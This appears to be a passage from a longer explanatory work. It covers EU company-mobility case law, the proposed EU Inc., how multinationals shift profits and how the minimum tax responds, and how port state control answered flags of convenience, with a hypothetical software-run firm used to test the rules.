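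In *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006) the Court held that a group may set up a subsidiary in a member state because taxes are lower there. Britain could tax the parent on the subsidiary's profits only if the subsidiary was part of a "wholly artificial arrangement" intended to escape the tax normally due. The test requires both an intention to obtain a tax advantage and objective evidence that the purpose of freedom of establishment has not been achieved. That purpose is to let a business take part in the economic life of another state through a fixed establishment there. Courts therefore look for things that outsiders can check, particularly premises, staff and equipment. If Cadbury's Dublin subsidiaries really carried on a finance business there, the tax motive did not matter.

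The two rulings are compatible, even though Centros had no premises or staff in England, because the freedom of establishment was being used in different places. The Brydes were using it to open a business in Denmark, where they did intend to trade. Cadbury Schweppes was using it to set up in Ireland, so it needed real activity there. The consequences also differ. A creditor can often protect itself against a thinly funded company by asking for a guarantee, but a tax authority cannot bargain over profits that a taxpayer has moved to a country where it has no real activity.

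### Moving a charter

A founder who picks a foreign charter at the start only needs other states to recognise it, but an existing company that wants to move also needs permission from the state it is leaving. Cartesio, a Hungarian partnership, wanted to move its head office to Italy while remaining a Hungarian entity. In *Cartesio* (2008), the Court followed *Daily Mail* and confirmed that Hungary could refuse, because each state decides what connection its own companies must keep with it. The Court also said that a state ordinarily may not stop a company from converting into a form governed by another member state's law if the other state accepts the conversion.

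The state a company leaves can still tax gains that built up before the move. National Grid Indus, a Dutch company, moved its management to Britain while it had a large unrealised currency gain. In *National Grid Indus* (2011), the Court let the Netherlands calculate the tax due on that gain when the company left. But demanding immediate payment was disproportionate, so the company had to be allowed to pay later.

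*VALE* (2012) concerned a company moving into a member state. VALE, an Italian building company, had left the Rome register to become a Hungarian company, but the Hungarian authorities would not record the Italian company as its predecessor. The Court held that because Hungary let domestic companies convert from one legal form to another, it could not bar foreign companies from converting. The judgment also described establishment as involving genuine economic activity in the host state, which seemed to rule out moving only the registration.

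*Polbud* (2017) removed most of that limit for company law. Polbud, a Polish construction company, moved its registered office to Luxembourg. The Polish registry would not delete it until it had gone through liquidation, which would have ended the company it was trying to move. The judges held that freedom of establishment lets a company move its registered office alone, even to benefit from more favourable law, as long as it meets Luxembourg's conditions for becoming a Luxembourg company. They also held that compulsory liquidation went too far, because Poland could protect creditors and employees in less drastic ways. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General (a court officer who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide), had thought that freedom of establishment should apply only if Polbud was really setting up in Luxembourg.

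Kokott's view fits the ordinary meaning of "establishment" better than the Court's, because it is hard to see what part of Polbud's business was established in Luxembourg. Under the Court's reading, the state that registers a company decides how much local substance the company needs, and may decide that an address is enough.

### What the host state may still impose

Even after these rulings, a member state could recognise a foreign company without applying the company's home law to every question about its management. According to *A Conflict-of-Laws Rule for Companies at Last?* (2024), published by EAPIL, an association of private international law scholars, most member states recognised companies from elsewhere in the European Economic Area but otherwise kept the real seat theory. The Court addressed this in *Edil Work 2* (2024).

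An Italian company had moved its registered office to Luxembourg and become a Luxembourg company called STE, but its head office and its only asset, a castle, stayed in Italy. Its director appointed a general agent who was neither a shareholder nor a manager. According to Harneys, an offshore law firm, the agent had power to perform all necessary acts "without exception or exclusion" within the company's purpose. In 2012 the agent transferred the castle to another company, which passed it on to Edil Work 2. STE sued to get it back, relying on the Italian company law it had left, which it said did not permit such a broad delegation.

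An Italian statute applied Italian law to companies whose main activity was in Italy. The Court held that Italy could not apply it in this general way to the management of a Luxembourg company. Protecting creditors, minority shareholders and employees is a legitimate aim, but the statute applied even when none of them was at risk. *Immovable Castles, Movable Companies and the Real Seat Criterion in Troubles* notes an exception for overriding mandatory provisions, which are rules a state considers so essential that they apply whatever law otherwise governs. It is uncertain how far this exception extends.

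Insolvency law gives the host state more power. Simona Kornhaas was the director of an English company that operated in Germany. After the company became insolvent, she paid out about €110,000 of its funds. The liquidator sued her under a German rule that requires directors to repay such sums. She argued that the rule was company law, so English law should apply instead. In *Kornhaas* (2015) the Court classified the rule as insolvency law, and an EU regulation applies the insolvency law of the state where the proceedings open. The Court also found no breach of freedom of establishment, because the rule applied only once the company was insolvent and did not affect whether it could form or set up in Germany.

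The host state also keeps its ordinary rules on how businesses behave, such as hygiene and employment law. Under *Centros*, Denmark could still punish fraud by a company or its members.

### The 2019 directive and the Unshell proposal

Directive 2019/2121 created a common procedure for companies that convert, merge or divide across borders. A company that wants to move its charter must obtain a certificate from an authority in the state it is leaving. The authority must refuse if it finds that the move has a criminal purpose, or an abusive or fraudulent purpose that leads to or aims at evading or circumventing the law. It normally has three months to decide and can take another three if it has serious doubts. The directive's preamble suggests looking at factors such as the company's employees, assets, tax residence and beneficial owners.

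The directive does not say exactly when seeking a more lenient law becomes circumvention, and *Polbud* prevents authorities from treating the two as the same. The check also applies only to companies that move, so a founder who registers abroad from the start, as the Brydes did, never needs the certificate.

The Commission's Unshell proposal of December 2021 would have gone further on tax. A company with mostly passive income, mostly cross-border business and outsourced management would have had to report whether it had its own premises, an active EU bank account, and a local director or mainly local staff. If it lacked these and could not rebut the presumption that it was a shell, it would have lost tax advantages under EU directives and tax treaties. EU tax measures need the agreement of every member state, which the proposal never got. Finance ministers ended work on it in June 2025, partly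 because it overlapped with existing reporting rules.

### EU Inc.

In March 2026 the European Commission proposed a new type of company, the EU Inc., that founders could choose in any member state instead of a national form. If they used standard articles, they could register one online within 48 hours for at most €100. It would need no minimum capital, which Denmark relied on in 1992 to protect creditors. The proposal would instead protect them by limiting payouts to shareholders. Before each payout, directors would have to certify that the company's assets would still exceed its liabilities and capital afterwards, and that it could pay its debts for the next 12 months. Directors who should have known their statement was wrong would be liable for the loss.

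Under the proposal, an EU Inc. would need a registered office in a member state and its central administration or principal place of business in the EU, but the two could be in different countries. National law would fill the gaps in the regulation, so it would still matter where the company registered. Other member states could not require the company to have a local representative or physical presence to complete the procedures for starting a business, but authorities could still examine applications for fraud or abuse.

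Trade unions warned during the consultation that the new form could lead to more shell companies and help employers avoid workers' rights. Employee representation on the board would follow the law of the registered office, so a company with most of its staff in Germany could register somewhere with weaker rules.

Governments agreed their negotiating position on 23 October 2026. The position would let member states refuse registration on grounds linked to money laundering or other crime, according to the Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to unified corporate rules, but anti-crime safeguards remain key*. It also includes an optional mechanism for companies whose workforce passes the threshold for employee participation in another state. But *EU Inc* (2026), by the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that governments removed a proposed central register. The European Parliament still has to agree to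 the final text.

### A company managed by software

Halyard, the hypothetical bookkeeping firm chartered in the British Virgin Islands, has no rights under Article 54. Suppose its owners replace it with an Estonian company. One human director in Tallinn signs documents, an AI system on rented servers in Sweden and Ireland makes the decisions, and all the customers are in Germany.

A court using the old German test would struggle to find this company's real seat. The director's home, the data centres and the office of the firm that supplies the AI system are all candidates, but the software could move to another data centre overnight, and there may be nobody in any of these places who turns basic decisions into daily management. The seat's location no longer affects recognition, so Germany must accept that the company exists if Estonia has validly registered it. Under *Polbud*, this would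 be true even if the company had moved its charter to Estonia solely because Estonian law is lenient.

*Edil Work 2* may matter even more, because STE's director had handed almost all his powers to an outsider. Whether a director may hand those powers to an AI system looks like a question about the company's management, which Estonian law would ordinarily govern. Germany probably could not apply a general company-law rule of its own that humans must make a company's decisions. It would have to show that the rule protected creditors, employees or others and went no further than necessary, or that it was an overriding mandatory provision. No EU court has decided such a case. The rules for the EU Inc. would be stricter, since the Commission's draft requires every director to be a natural person and at least one to live in the EU. The draft lets directors delegate powers to "individuals" and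 does not mention software.

Insolvency could be a problem for Germany. The main proceedings open where a company has its centre of main interests, the place where it regularly administers its business in a way outsiders can recognise. The law presumes this is the registered office unless the evidence points elsewhere. Kornhaas's company visibly operated in Germany, but a firm without an office may leave too little evidence to rebut the presumption. Creditors would then have to rely on Estonian insolvency law. They could not easily open secondary proceedings in Germany either, because those require a place of operations with "human means and assets", and this company has no staff there.

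The tax test could work against an AI-run subsidiary. Under *Cadbury Schweppes*, courts look at premises, staff and equipment, and the subsidiary may have only rented computing power, even if it serves thousands of real customers. A tax authority could argue that it is wholly artificial, and the owners could reply that the business is genuine and doesn't need people. The absence of a human planner would probably not protect the subsidiary, because courts can infer the purpose of an arrangement from objective facts.

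An ownerless entity might not be able to claim the treaty's protection. Article 54 excludes non-profit-making bodies, so a foundation run by software would probably have to show that it pursues profit, even though it has no shareholders to pay.

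## How do firms shift profits to tax havens, and what has reduced it?

Multinational groups shift profits by recording them in a low-tax subsidiary when people and equipment elsewhere produced them. Mr and Mrs Bryde needed only an English charter to avoid Danish capital rules, but a group that wants to pay less tax usually has to change where its income arises as well. In *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, Gidron, Wier and Zucman estimate that groups shifted $1,038 billion to tax havens in 2023, or 34 percent of the profits companies booked outside their headquarters country. Much of this shifting is lawful, and governments' attempts to reduce it have had mixed results.

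### Residence, establishment and transfer pricing

A country has its broadest taxing rights over companies that are tax-resident there. The United States treats a company as resident if it is incorporated there, wherever its directors meet. Britain also counts companies incorporated elsewhere if their directors exercise central management and control in Britain. When two countries claim the same company, many treaties assign it to its place of effective management, where people make its key commercial decisions. Newer treaties often leave the two tax authorities to agree on where the company is resident. A company may be resident nowhere if it is incorporated in a country that considers only management and managed in a country that considers only incorporation.

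Tax treaties ordinarily let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there. A permanent establishment is a fixed place of business, such as an office or factory, or an agent who regularly concludes contracts for the company. Halyard, the hypothetical bookkeeping firm, has customers in Germany but no office or agent there, so Germany probably cannot tax its profits. The servers it uses in Iceland could be a permanent establishment if it owns or leases them, but probably not if it only buys hosting.

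Transfer pricing means setting the prices that companies in the same group charge each other. Each subsidiary is a separate taxpayer, so these prices determine where the group reports its profit. Gidron and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this. A subsidiary in a high-tax country can sell to a low-tax affiliate at low prices and buy from it at high ones. It can also borrow from the affiliate and deduct the interest. Finally, the group can move patents and trademarks to the affiliate, which then charges the other companies in the group to use them.

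Most countries require corporate groups to follow the arm's length principle, under which related companies must charge each other what unrelated companies would have charged. A tax inspector can check the price of copper against the market, but a group may never have licensed its most valuable patent to an outsider, which leaves no market price for comparison.

### A patent in a haven

Suppose a group called Tarn sells insulin pumps through a subsidiary in a country with a 25 percent corporate tax. The subsidiary has $1 billion of sales and $900 million of costs, so it earns $100 million in profit and pays $25 million in tax.

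Tarn then transfers the patent on the pump to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax. Tarn may owe tax on the patent's value at the time of the transfer, so the transfer is cheapest early on, before anyone knows how well the pump will sell. The operating subsidiary now pays the haven subsidiary a royalty of 8 percent of sales, or $80 million, and deducts it. Its taxable profit falls to $20 million and its tax to $5 million. The haven subsidiary pays no tax on the royalty. Tarn saves $20 million a year without moving its engineers or factories.

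A high-tax country might withhold tax on a royalty paid directly to a haven, so corporate groups have often sent such payments through a third country with better tax treaties.

### The Double Irish

The Double Irish relied on the difference between the Irish and American residence tests. An American group set up two companies in Ireland. The first held the non-US rights to the group's patents or software. Ireland treated this company as non-resident because its directors managed it from somewhere like Bermuda, while the United States treated it as foreign because it was incorporated in Ireland. The second company, which was resident in Ireland, sold to customers abroad and paid most of its income to the first as royalties, which left little for Ireland to tax at 12.5 percent.

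US law would normally have taxed royalties between two foreign subsidiaries immediately. But regulations from the 1990s let the group treat the second subsidiary as a branch of the first, so the payment did not exist for US tax purposes. Some groups also put a Dutch company between the two to avoid Irish withholding tax, an arrangement called the Dutch sandwich.

Google's parent, Alphabet, used such a structure. It made $19.2 billion of revenue in Bermuda in 2016 with hardly any staff there, according to *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2018). Ireland closed the gap for new companies in 2015 and for existing ones at the end of 2020. Many groups then moved their patents to Irish-resident companies, which could deduct the purchase price over several years. Gidron and colleagues estimate that Ireland still received $184 billion of shifted profit in 2023, more than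 any other country.

### The Apple case

Apple ran most of its sales outside the Americas through two companies incorporated in Ireland, Apple Sales International and Apple Operations Europe. Neither was tax-resident in any country. They were not resident in Ireland because Apple managed them from abroad, or in the United States because they were not incorporated there.

Ireland could tax what the Irish branches of two Apple companies earned. In rulings in 1991 and 2007, the Irish tax authority accepted a method that allocated most of the companies' profits to their "head offices", which had no premises or employees. The European Commission calculated that one of the companies, Apple Sales International, paid an effective tax rate of 0.005 percent in 2014. In 2016 the Commission decided that the rulings were unlawful state aid because they gave Apple a selective advantage, and it ordered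 Ireland to recover up to €13 billion plus interest. Ireland and Apple both appealed.

The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2020 because it thought the Commission had not proved that the profits belonged to the Irish branches. On 10 September 2024 the European Court of Justice reversed that judgment and upheld the Commission's decision. The Court compared the branches' work with the head offices' work. Since the head offices could not have managed Apple's intellectual property licences, the profits from those licences belonged to the branches. Work by Apple's American parent did not count as work by the head offices. Ireland collected about €14 billion, including interest.

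The judgment concerned how Ireland had applied its former rules to one group. It does not stop a member state from setting a low rate for everyone, and countries outside the EU have no equivalent of the state aid rules.

### Inversions

An American company's tax residence depends on where it is incorporated, so it cannot become foreign by moving its head office. In an inversion, it instead becomes the subsidiary of a foreign parent. Until 2018 the United States taxed American groups at 35 percent on their worldwide profits, with a credit for foreign tax. They could usually delay the tax on foreign profits by leaving the money abroad. A foreign parent let them put future foreign business outside the American system. It could also lend to the American company, which then deducted the interest.

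In the simplest version, shareholders exchanged their shares in an American company for shares in a new Bermuda one that had no business of its own. Congress stopped this in 2004. The United States now treats the foreign parent as American if the old shareholders end up with at least 80 percent of it and the group has no substantial business in the parent's country. If they end up with between 60 and 80 percent, the parent remains foreign but the group loses some tax benefits.

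Firms responded by merging with real foreign companies large enough that their own shareholders would hold less than 80 percent of the combined company. The Treasury tightened the calculation in 2014 and again in April 2016, when it began to disregard shares that a foreign company had issued to buy other American firms in the previous three years. Two days later Pfizer abandoned its $160 billion merger with Allergan, an Irish company that had grown through such purchases. In 2017 Congress cut the corporate rate to 21 percent and exempted most dividends from foreign subsidiaries, and inversions have been rare since. The lower rate also made leaving less worthwhile, so it is hard to say how much of the decline is due to the anti-inversion rules.

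### Estimates of shifted profits

The best-known estimate is that multinationals shifted 36 percent of their foreign profits, or $616 billion, to havens in 2015. It comes from the published version of *Missing Profits* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022), which compares the profits of foreign-owned and local firms in each haven. In Ireland, foreign-owned firms reported about $8 of pre-tax profit for every dollar of wages they paid, while local firms reported about 50 cents. The study assumes that without profit shifting, foreign-owned firms would have the same ratio of profits to wages as local firms, and it counts the excess as shifted. In high-tax countries, foreign-owned firms are slightly less profitable than local ones.

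As a check, the study added up unusually large payments of royalties, interest and management fees into havens and got $649 billion, close to the first total. It also found that American groups shifted more than half of their foreign profits, compared with about a quarter for other groups.

Such estimates are often criticized for counting the same profits twice. Suppose an American parent owns a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns a German factory that earns $10 million. The main US government survey records that $10 million as income of the factory and again as income of the holding company, so half of the recorded total seems to be in a haven. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, corrected an earlier estimate by the economist Kimberly Clausing for this error. The correction reduced the estimated US revenue loss for 2012 from between $77 billion and $111 billion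 to about $10 billion.

This is a serious problem for work that uses the American survey. It affects the 36 percent figure much less because, as Gidron and colleagues point out, the national accounts and foreign affiliate statistics behind that figure do not count the same profits twice.

The assumption that foreign and local firms would otherwise be equally profitable is more questionable. An American drug maker in Cork might earn more per worker than an Irish building firm for reasons unrelated to tax. Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in capital intensity could explain no more than 10 percent of foreign firms' excess profitability, and that research spending and industry did not explain much of it either. But there is no agreed way to decide where the profit from a patent belongs, so any estimate depends partly on convention. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2023) used a different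 source, the reports that large groups file on their profits in each country, and estimated that firms shifted over $850 billion in 2017. Blouin and Robinson warn that those reports may also contain double counting.

Gidron and colleagues have extended the original method to 2023. The profits shifted to tax havens grew by 69 percent from 2015, but total foreign profits grew by 80 percent, so the share shifted fell by two percentage points. The tax revenue lost fell from 8.4 to 7.6 percent of worldwide corporate tax revenue. These declines are small, but the share shifted had been rising by about 0.7 percentage points a year before 2015 and would have passed 40 percent if that had continued.

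American groups account for the whole decline. They shifted over half of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41 percent in 2023, while the share for other groups rose from 27 to 31 percent. This makes the 2017 American reform a more likely cause than the international measures, which applied to American and other groups alike. Even so, *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting* (Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman, 2026) found that havens' share of American groups' foreign profits was still stable in 2020. By then the groups were booking slightly less of their profit abroad, partly because some had brought intellectual property home.

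### Bank secrecy and the BEPS project

Automatic exchange of bank information targets individuals who hide money offshore, rather than firms that shift profits. A 2010 US law requires foreign banks to report their American customers or lose 30 percent of certain payments from the United States. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a similar standard for other countries in 2014, and more than 100 jurisdictions now use it. Under this standard, a bank in Jersey, for example, identifies where each customer is tax-resident and reports the customer's balance and income every year to the Jersey authorities, who send the data to the customer's home country. If the customer is a company that mostly holds investments, the bank must also report the people who control it. The United States has not joined the OECD system.

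The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that offshore evasion by individuals had fallen to about a third of its former level in under ten years. That is a much larger reduction than anyone has found for corporate profit shifting. The difference makes sense because individuals relied on secrecy, while a company like Tarn can disclose its royalty in full and still avoid the tax.

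The OECD's base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS) project produced 15 sets of measures against corporate tax avoidance in 2015. Groups with revenue of at least €750 million must now tell tax authorities how much they earn, how much tax they pay and how many people they employ in each country. New treaty rules deny treaty benefits to arrangements made chiefly to obtain them. Under the revised transfer pricing guidelines, a subsidiary that owns a patent should earn little from it unless its own people develop the patent and control the risks. Tarn would have to employ capable managers in the haven or accept a smaller royalty there. It is unclear how an inspector would apply this test to a subsidiary where software made the decisions instead of people.

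BEPS mostly tried to enforce the arm's length principle more strictly. Tarn still gained 25 cents for every dollar it could justify moving. Gidron and colleagues cite research suggesting that tougher enforcement mainly created more work for tax professionals.

### The 15 percent minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax, often called Pillar Two, that reduces what a group can gain by shifting. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The group first works out its effective rate in each country by dividing the tax it pays there by its profit there. If the rate is below 15 percent, it owes a top-up:

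Top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − deduction for payroll and tangible assets)

For 2026 the deduction is 9.4 percent of the group's payroll in that country plus 7.4 percent of the value of its tangible assets there. Both percentages fall to 5 by 2033. The deduction leaves countries some room to use low taxes to attract real factories.

Suppose Tarn's haven subsidiary has a payroll of $2 million and $1 million of equipment. It can deduct $188,000 for payroll and $74,000 for equipment, or about $0.26 million in total. Its effective tax rate is zero, so the top-up tax is 15 percent of $79.74 million, which is $11.96 million.

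| $ million | Patent in the high-tax country | Patent in the haven | Patent in the haven, with the minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit in the high-tax country | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Profit in the haven | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Tax at 25 percent | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Top-up tax | 0 | 0 | 11.96 |
| Total tax | 25 | 5 | 16.96 |

Tarn still saves about $8 million by using the haven, down from $20 million. If it moved a real factory there, with a payroll of $100 million and equipment worth $300 million, the deduction would be $31.6 million and the top-up on the same profit would fall to $7.26 million. A software-run business that bought its computing power from a cloud provider would have almost nothing to deduct. However, the minimum tax does not apply below €750 million in revenue, and few such businesses are likely to reach that level soon.

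The haven can collect the top-up first, through a domestic minimum tax. If it does not, the country of the group's parent collects it under the income inclusion rule, which resembles the British tax on Cadbury Schweppes's Dublin subsidiaries. If the parent's country has no such rule, the undertaxed profits rule lets the other countries where the group operates collect the top-up. They divide it according to their shares of the group's employees and tangible assets, weighted equally.

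For example, suppose two countries apply the backstop to Tarn, and one has three-quarters of the employees and half of the assets. Its share is 62.5 percent, so it collects about $7.5 million, usually by denying deductions to Tarn's local subsidiary. It can do this without the consent of the haven or the parent's country, because the subsidiary has staff and property that it can reach. Tarn could avoid the tax only by giving up its business in every country that applies the rule.

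The backstop also reduces what a haven gains by staying out. Tarn owes the $11.96 million anyway, so a haven that declines to collect it leaves the money to other governments. Ireland adopted a domestic top-up tax in 2024, and Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 percent for large groups in 2025.

### The exemption for American groups

American politicians objected that the backstop would let foreign governments tax profits with no connection to their territory. For example, a French subsidiary might owe tax on the profits of a Bermuda sister company it did not own. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries with such rules, but dropped it after the G7 governments agreed in June to exempt American groups.

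On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that the wider group of countries had accepted this, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026). The justification was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. Under the side-by-side arrangement, groups with an American ultimate parent can choose to be exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the backstop everywhere. Any country with a suitable tax system can qualify, but only the United States has done so so far, according to DLA Piper (2026). The exemption does not cover 2024 or 2025, Grant Thornton notes, and American groups must still pay the domestic top-up taxes of the countries where they operate.

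The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it pools those profits across countries. Suppose Tarn's parent is American. After paying the royalty, the high-tax subsidiary makes $100 million and pays $25 million in tax. The haven subsidiary makes $80 million and pays nothing. On a simplified calculation, the American tax is 12.6 percent of the combined $180 million, or $22.68 million, less a $22.5 million credit for 90 percent of the foreign tax. Tarn owes the United States $180,000. Under the ordinary minimum tax, it would have owed $11.96 million on the haven profits regardless of what it paid elsewhere.

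This reopens the competition that the backstop was meant to end. A haven without a domestic top-up tax can again offer American groups a real saving, and a haven that has one now has more reason to repeal it. This matters because about half of all shifted profits in the *Missing Profits* study belonged to groups with American parents. Foreign groups may also have a new reason to put an American company at the top, the opposite of an inversion, although they would then come under American tax rules.

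No one knows yet how large the effect will be. ABS News Service's *U.S. Companies Avoid Over $40 Billion in Taxes* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* review of nearly 500 companies' filings, which found that they avoided at least $40 billion in taxes since the start of 2025. The article attributes this to the American withdrawal from the deal, but much of the period came before the exemption took effect. Governments plan to review the arrangement by 2029, according to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*.

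### The UN tax convention

Pillar One of the 2021 agreement would have given countries with many customers a share of the largest groups' profits, even where the groups had no permanent establishment, but it has stalled. Many developing countries felt that the OECD process had neglected their interests, and African governments led by Nigeria moved the subject to the United Nations.

UN members are negotiating a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services and one on tax disputes. Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, reports that the sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to run until 10 December. Three more sessions are planned for 2027, and the texts are due at the General Assembly that September. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.

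The hardest question in the talks on a UN tax convention is which countries may tax what. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a campaign group's running account of the talks, reports that Indonesia wanted the text to recognise economic activity without physical presence, and that Pakistan complained that the latest draft of the article on taxing rights gave nobody a right to tax. Eurodad, another campaign network, objects in *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) that the draft protocols still rely heavily on transfer pricing and existing treaties.

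The services protocol could matter most for a firm like Halyard. If Germany joined a strong version, it might be able to tax Halyard's income from German customers even though Halyard has no office there. Such a tax would also apply to American firms that sell in participating countries, whether or not the United States signed. Washington has opposed similar national taxes on digital services and could retaliate.

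## How did ports answer flags of convenience?

A flag of convenience is the flag of a country with which a ship's owner has little other connection. European governments responded to these flags by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports and detaining or excluding those that fell below international standards. Port inspections are the best-developed example of a market-access rule, which applies to anyone who enters a market or port, wherever they are registered. A German tax on Halyard's sales to German customers would work the same way.

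### The nationality of ships

The high seas belong to no country, so the law of the flag state governs a ship there. The flag state registers the ship, decides how many crew it needs and how qualified they must be, certifies its hull and equipment, and can prosecute crimes on board. Many flag states leave technical surveys to private firms called classification societies. International conventions set minimum standards, but each flag state is mainly responsible for enforcing them on its own ships. A ship without a nationality has no state to protest on its behalf, and Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets foreign warships board it.

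Traditional registries mostly accept ships owned by the country's nationals or companies. An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships with few conditions. The owner typically pays a fee and an annual charge based on the ship's size, owes the flag state no tax on profits, and can hire a crew from anywhere. The country earns money from ships that may never visit it, much as Delaware does from company charters.

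American owners began moving ships to Panama's register after the First World War. In October 1922 the US Attorney General ruled that Prohibition applied on American ships everywhere. United American Lines soon put two of its liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, under the Panamanian flag so that passengers could drink. Cheaper crews and freedom from American labour and safety rules attracted owners for longer. Liberia opened its register in 1948 with help from Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, and a company in Virginia now runs it.

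Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the world's largest ship registries at the start of 2026, according to *Maritime and other transport* by UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD). A year earlier, they had 17.4, 15.2 and 12.5 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, as Voronoi's *The Maritime Giants* shows. Greek owners had 5,124 ships at that time, but only 562 flew the Greek flag, To Vima reports. The ten largest open registries hold 55 percent of world tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

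### The genuine link

Article 91 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. It also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but does not define the term. A 1986 UN convention would have required some national involvement in owning or crewing ships, but it never took effect because too few states ratified it.

The *Saiga* was a tanker with a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Swiss charterer and a Ukrainian captain, and it flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. In 1997, Guinean patrol boats fired on and seized it after it sold fuel to fishing boats off Guinea. Saint Vincent sued. Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality because there was no genuine link between the ship and Saint Vincent.

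The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1999). It held that the genuine link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A state that thinks a flag state is neglecting a ship can report the facts, and the flag state must then investigate. The ship's provisional registration in Saint Vincent had expired about six weeks before the arrest, but the tribunal still treated the ship as Vincentian. Warioba (1999) dissented and accused Saint Vincent of misleading the tribunal about the registration certificate.

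In *M/V Virginia G* (2014), the tribunal interpreted the genuine link as the flag state's duty to control a ship effectively after registering it, not as a condition for registration. That is an odd reading of Article 91, but there is a practical argument for it. If any coastal state could reject a flag because the ship's owner lived elsewhere, it could challenge about half of the world's tonnage, and the crews could be left without any state's protection.

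### Port state control

Ports had more success because they did not need to question a ship's nationality. A foreign ship ordinarily has no right to enter another country's port, so the port state can set conditions for entry.

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker owned by an American oil company, broke up off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. The public outcry led 14 European countries to sign the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in January 1982, according to IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*. It now has 27 active members, including Canada. Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. Inspectors check foreign ships against existing conventions on matters such as fire safety, pollution and crew training, as the memorandum creates no safety standards of its own.

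The process starts with a risk profile, which a shared database recalculates every day. The table gives the scoring in the 2018 text of the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the black list | 1 or 2, depending on its record |
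| Classification society with a poor record | 1 |
| Operating company with a poor record | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

A ship with five or more points is high-risk. For example, a 20-year-old oil tanker with a clean record scores 3 under the Liberian flag, but if its owner moves it to Cameroon's register, it scores 5 and becomes high-risk. A ship must meet several conditions to be low-risk, including flying a flag on the white list.

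The later steps appear in British guidance, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026* (2026):

1. **Inspection.** A high-risk ship is due for inspection 6 months after its last one, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36. The inspector checks the certificates and the general condition of the ship, and looks more closely if there are signs of trouble. High-risk ships always get a fuller inspection and must stay in port until it is finished.
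2. **Detention.** If the inspector finds a defect that is clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the ship must stay until someone repairs it or the authority lets it sail to a repair yard. The owner pays for the inspection.
3. **Banning.** Repeated detentions lead to a ban from the ports of every member. The first ban lasts at least 3 months, the second 12 and the third 24. A ship can return from a third ban only if, among other conditions, it flies a white-list flag. Another detention after that excludes it permanently.

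Under the 2018 text, a ship faces a ban after its third detention in 36 months if its flag is on the black list, or in 24 months if its flag is on the grey list. Changing the ship's flag or owner does not lift the ban.

The white, grey and black lists come from three years of inspections. The members allow a detention rate of 7 percent and add a margin for chance. If N is the number of inspections, the limits are:

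Black-to-grey limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Grey-to-white limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has 40 flags on its white list, 19 on its grey list and 10 on its black list, effective July 2026. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. For that number of inspections, a flag goes on the black list if its ships had more than 433 detentions and on the white list if they had fewer than 369. Panama's ships had 338, so Panama is on the white list.

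### The Maritime Labour Convention clause

The 2006 Maritime Labour Convention sets minimum conditions for seafarers, including pay, hours, food and medical care. Treaties ordinarily bind only the states that join them, so a registry could have stayed out and offered owners cheaper crews. Article V(7) removes much of that advantage by requiring member states to ensure that ships from non-member states do not receive more favourable treatment than ships from member states.

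Lo Piccolo's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause* (2022), on the website of the Bahamas' open registry, explains that the clause aims to protect ships of ratifying countries from a competitive disadvantage. RISK4SEA's *1.5 Ships of Non-Parties* notes that several other conventions have a similar clause, including those on pollution and crew training.

The clause imposes no duty on a flag state that has not joined the convention, and that state's law can still allow lower standards. But when one of its ships calls at Rotterdam, a Dutch inspector applies the convention anyway, and has to examine conditions on board more closely because the ship has no convention certificate. In late 2024, members of the Paris MoU checked wages and employment agreements on 3,863 ships and detained 30 for related failings. The Paris MoU took this as a sign of good compliance, although false wage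 records can be hard to spot in a short visit.

### A second condition for entry

Port state control does not change the flag state's law, but complying with that law is no longer enough for entry. Suppose the Comoros certifies an old bulk carrier whose lifeboats do not launch. The certificate may still be valid under Comorian law, and the ship can keep trading between ports that accept it. But if the ship calls at Antwerp, Belgian inspectors can detain it until the lifeboats work. An owner who chose the flag partly to save on repairs loses that saving on any route that includes Antwerp.

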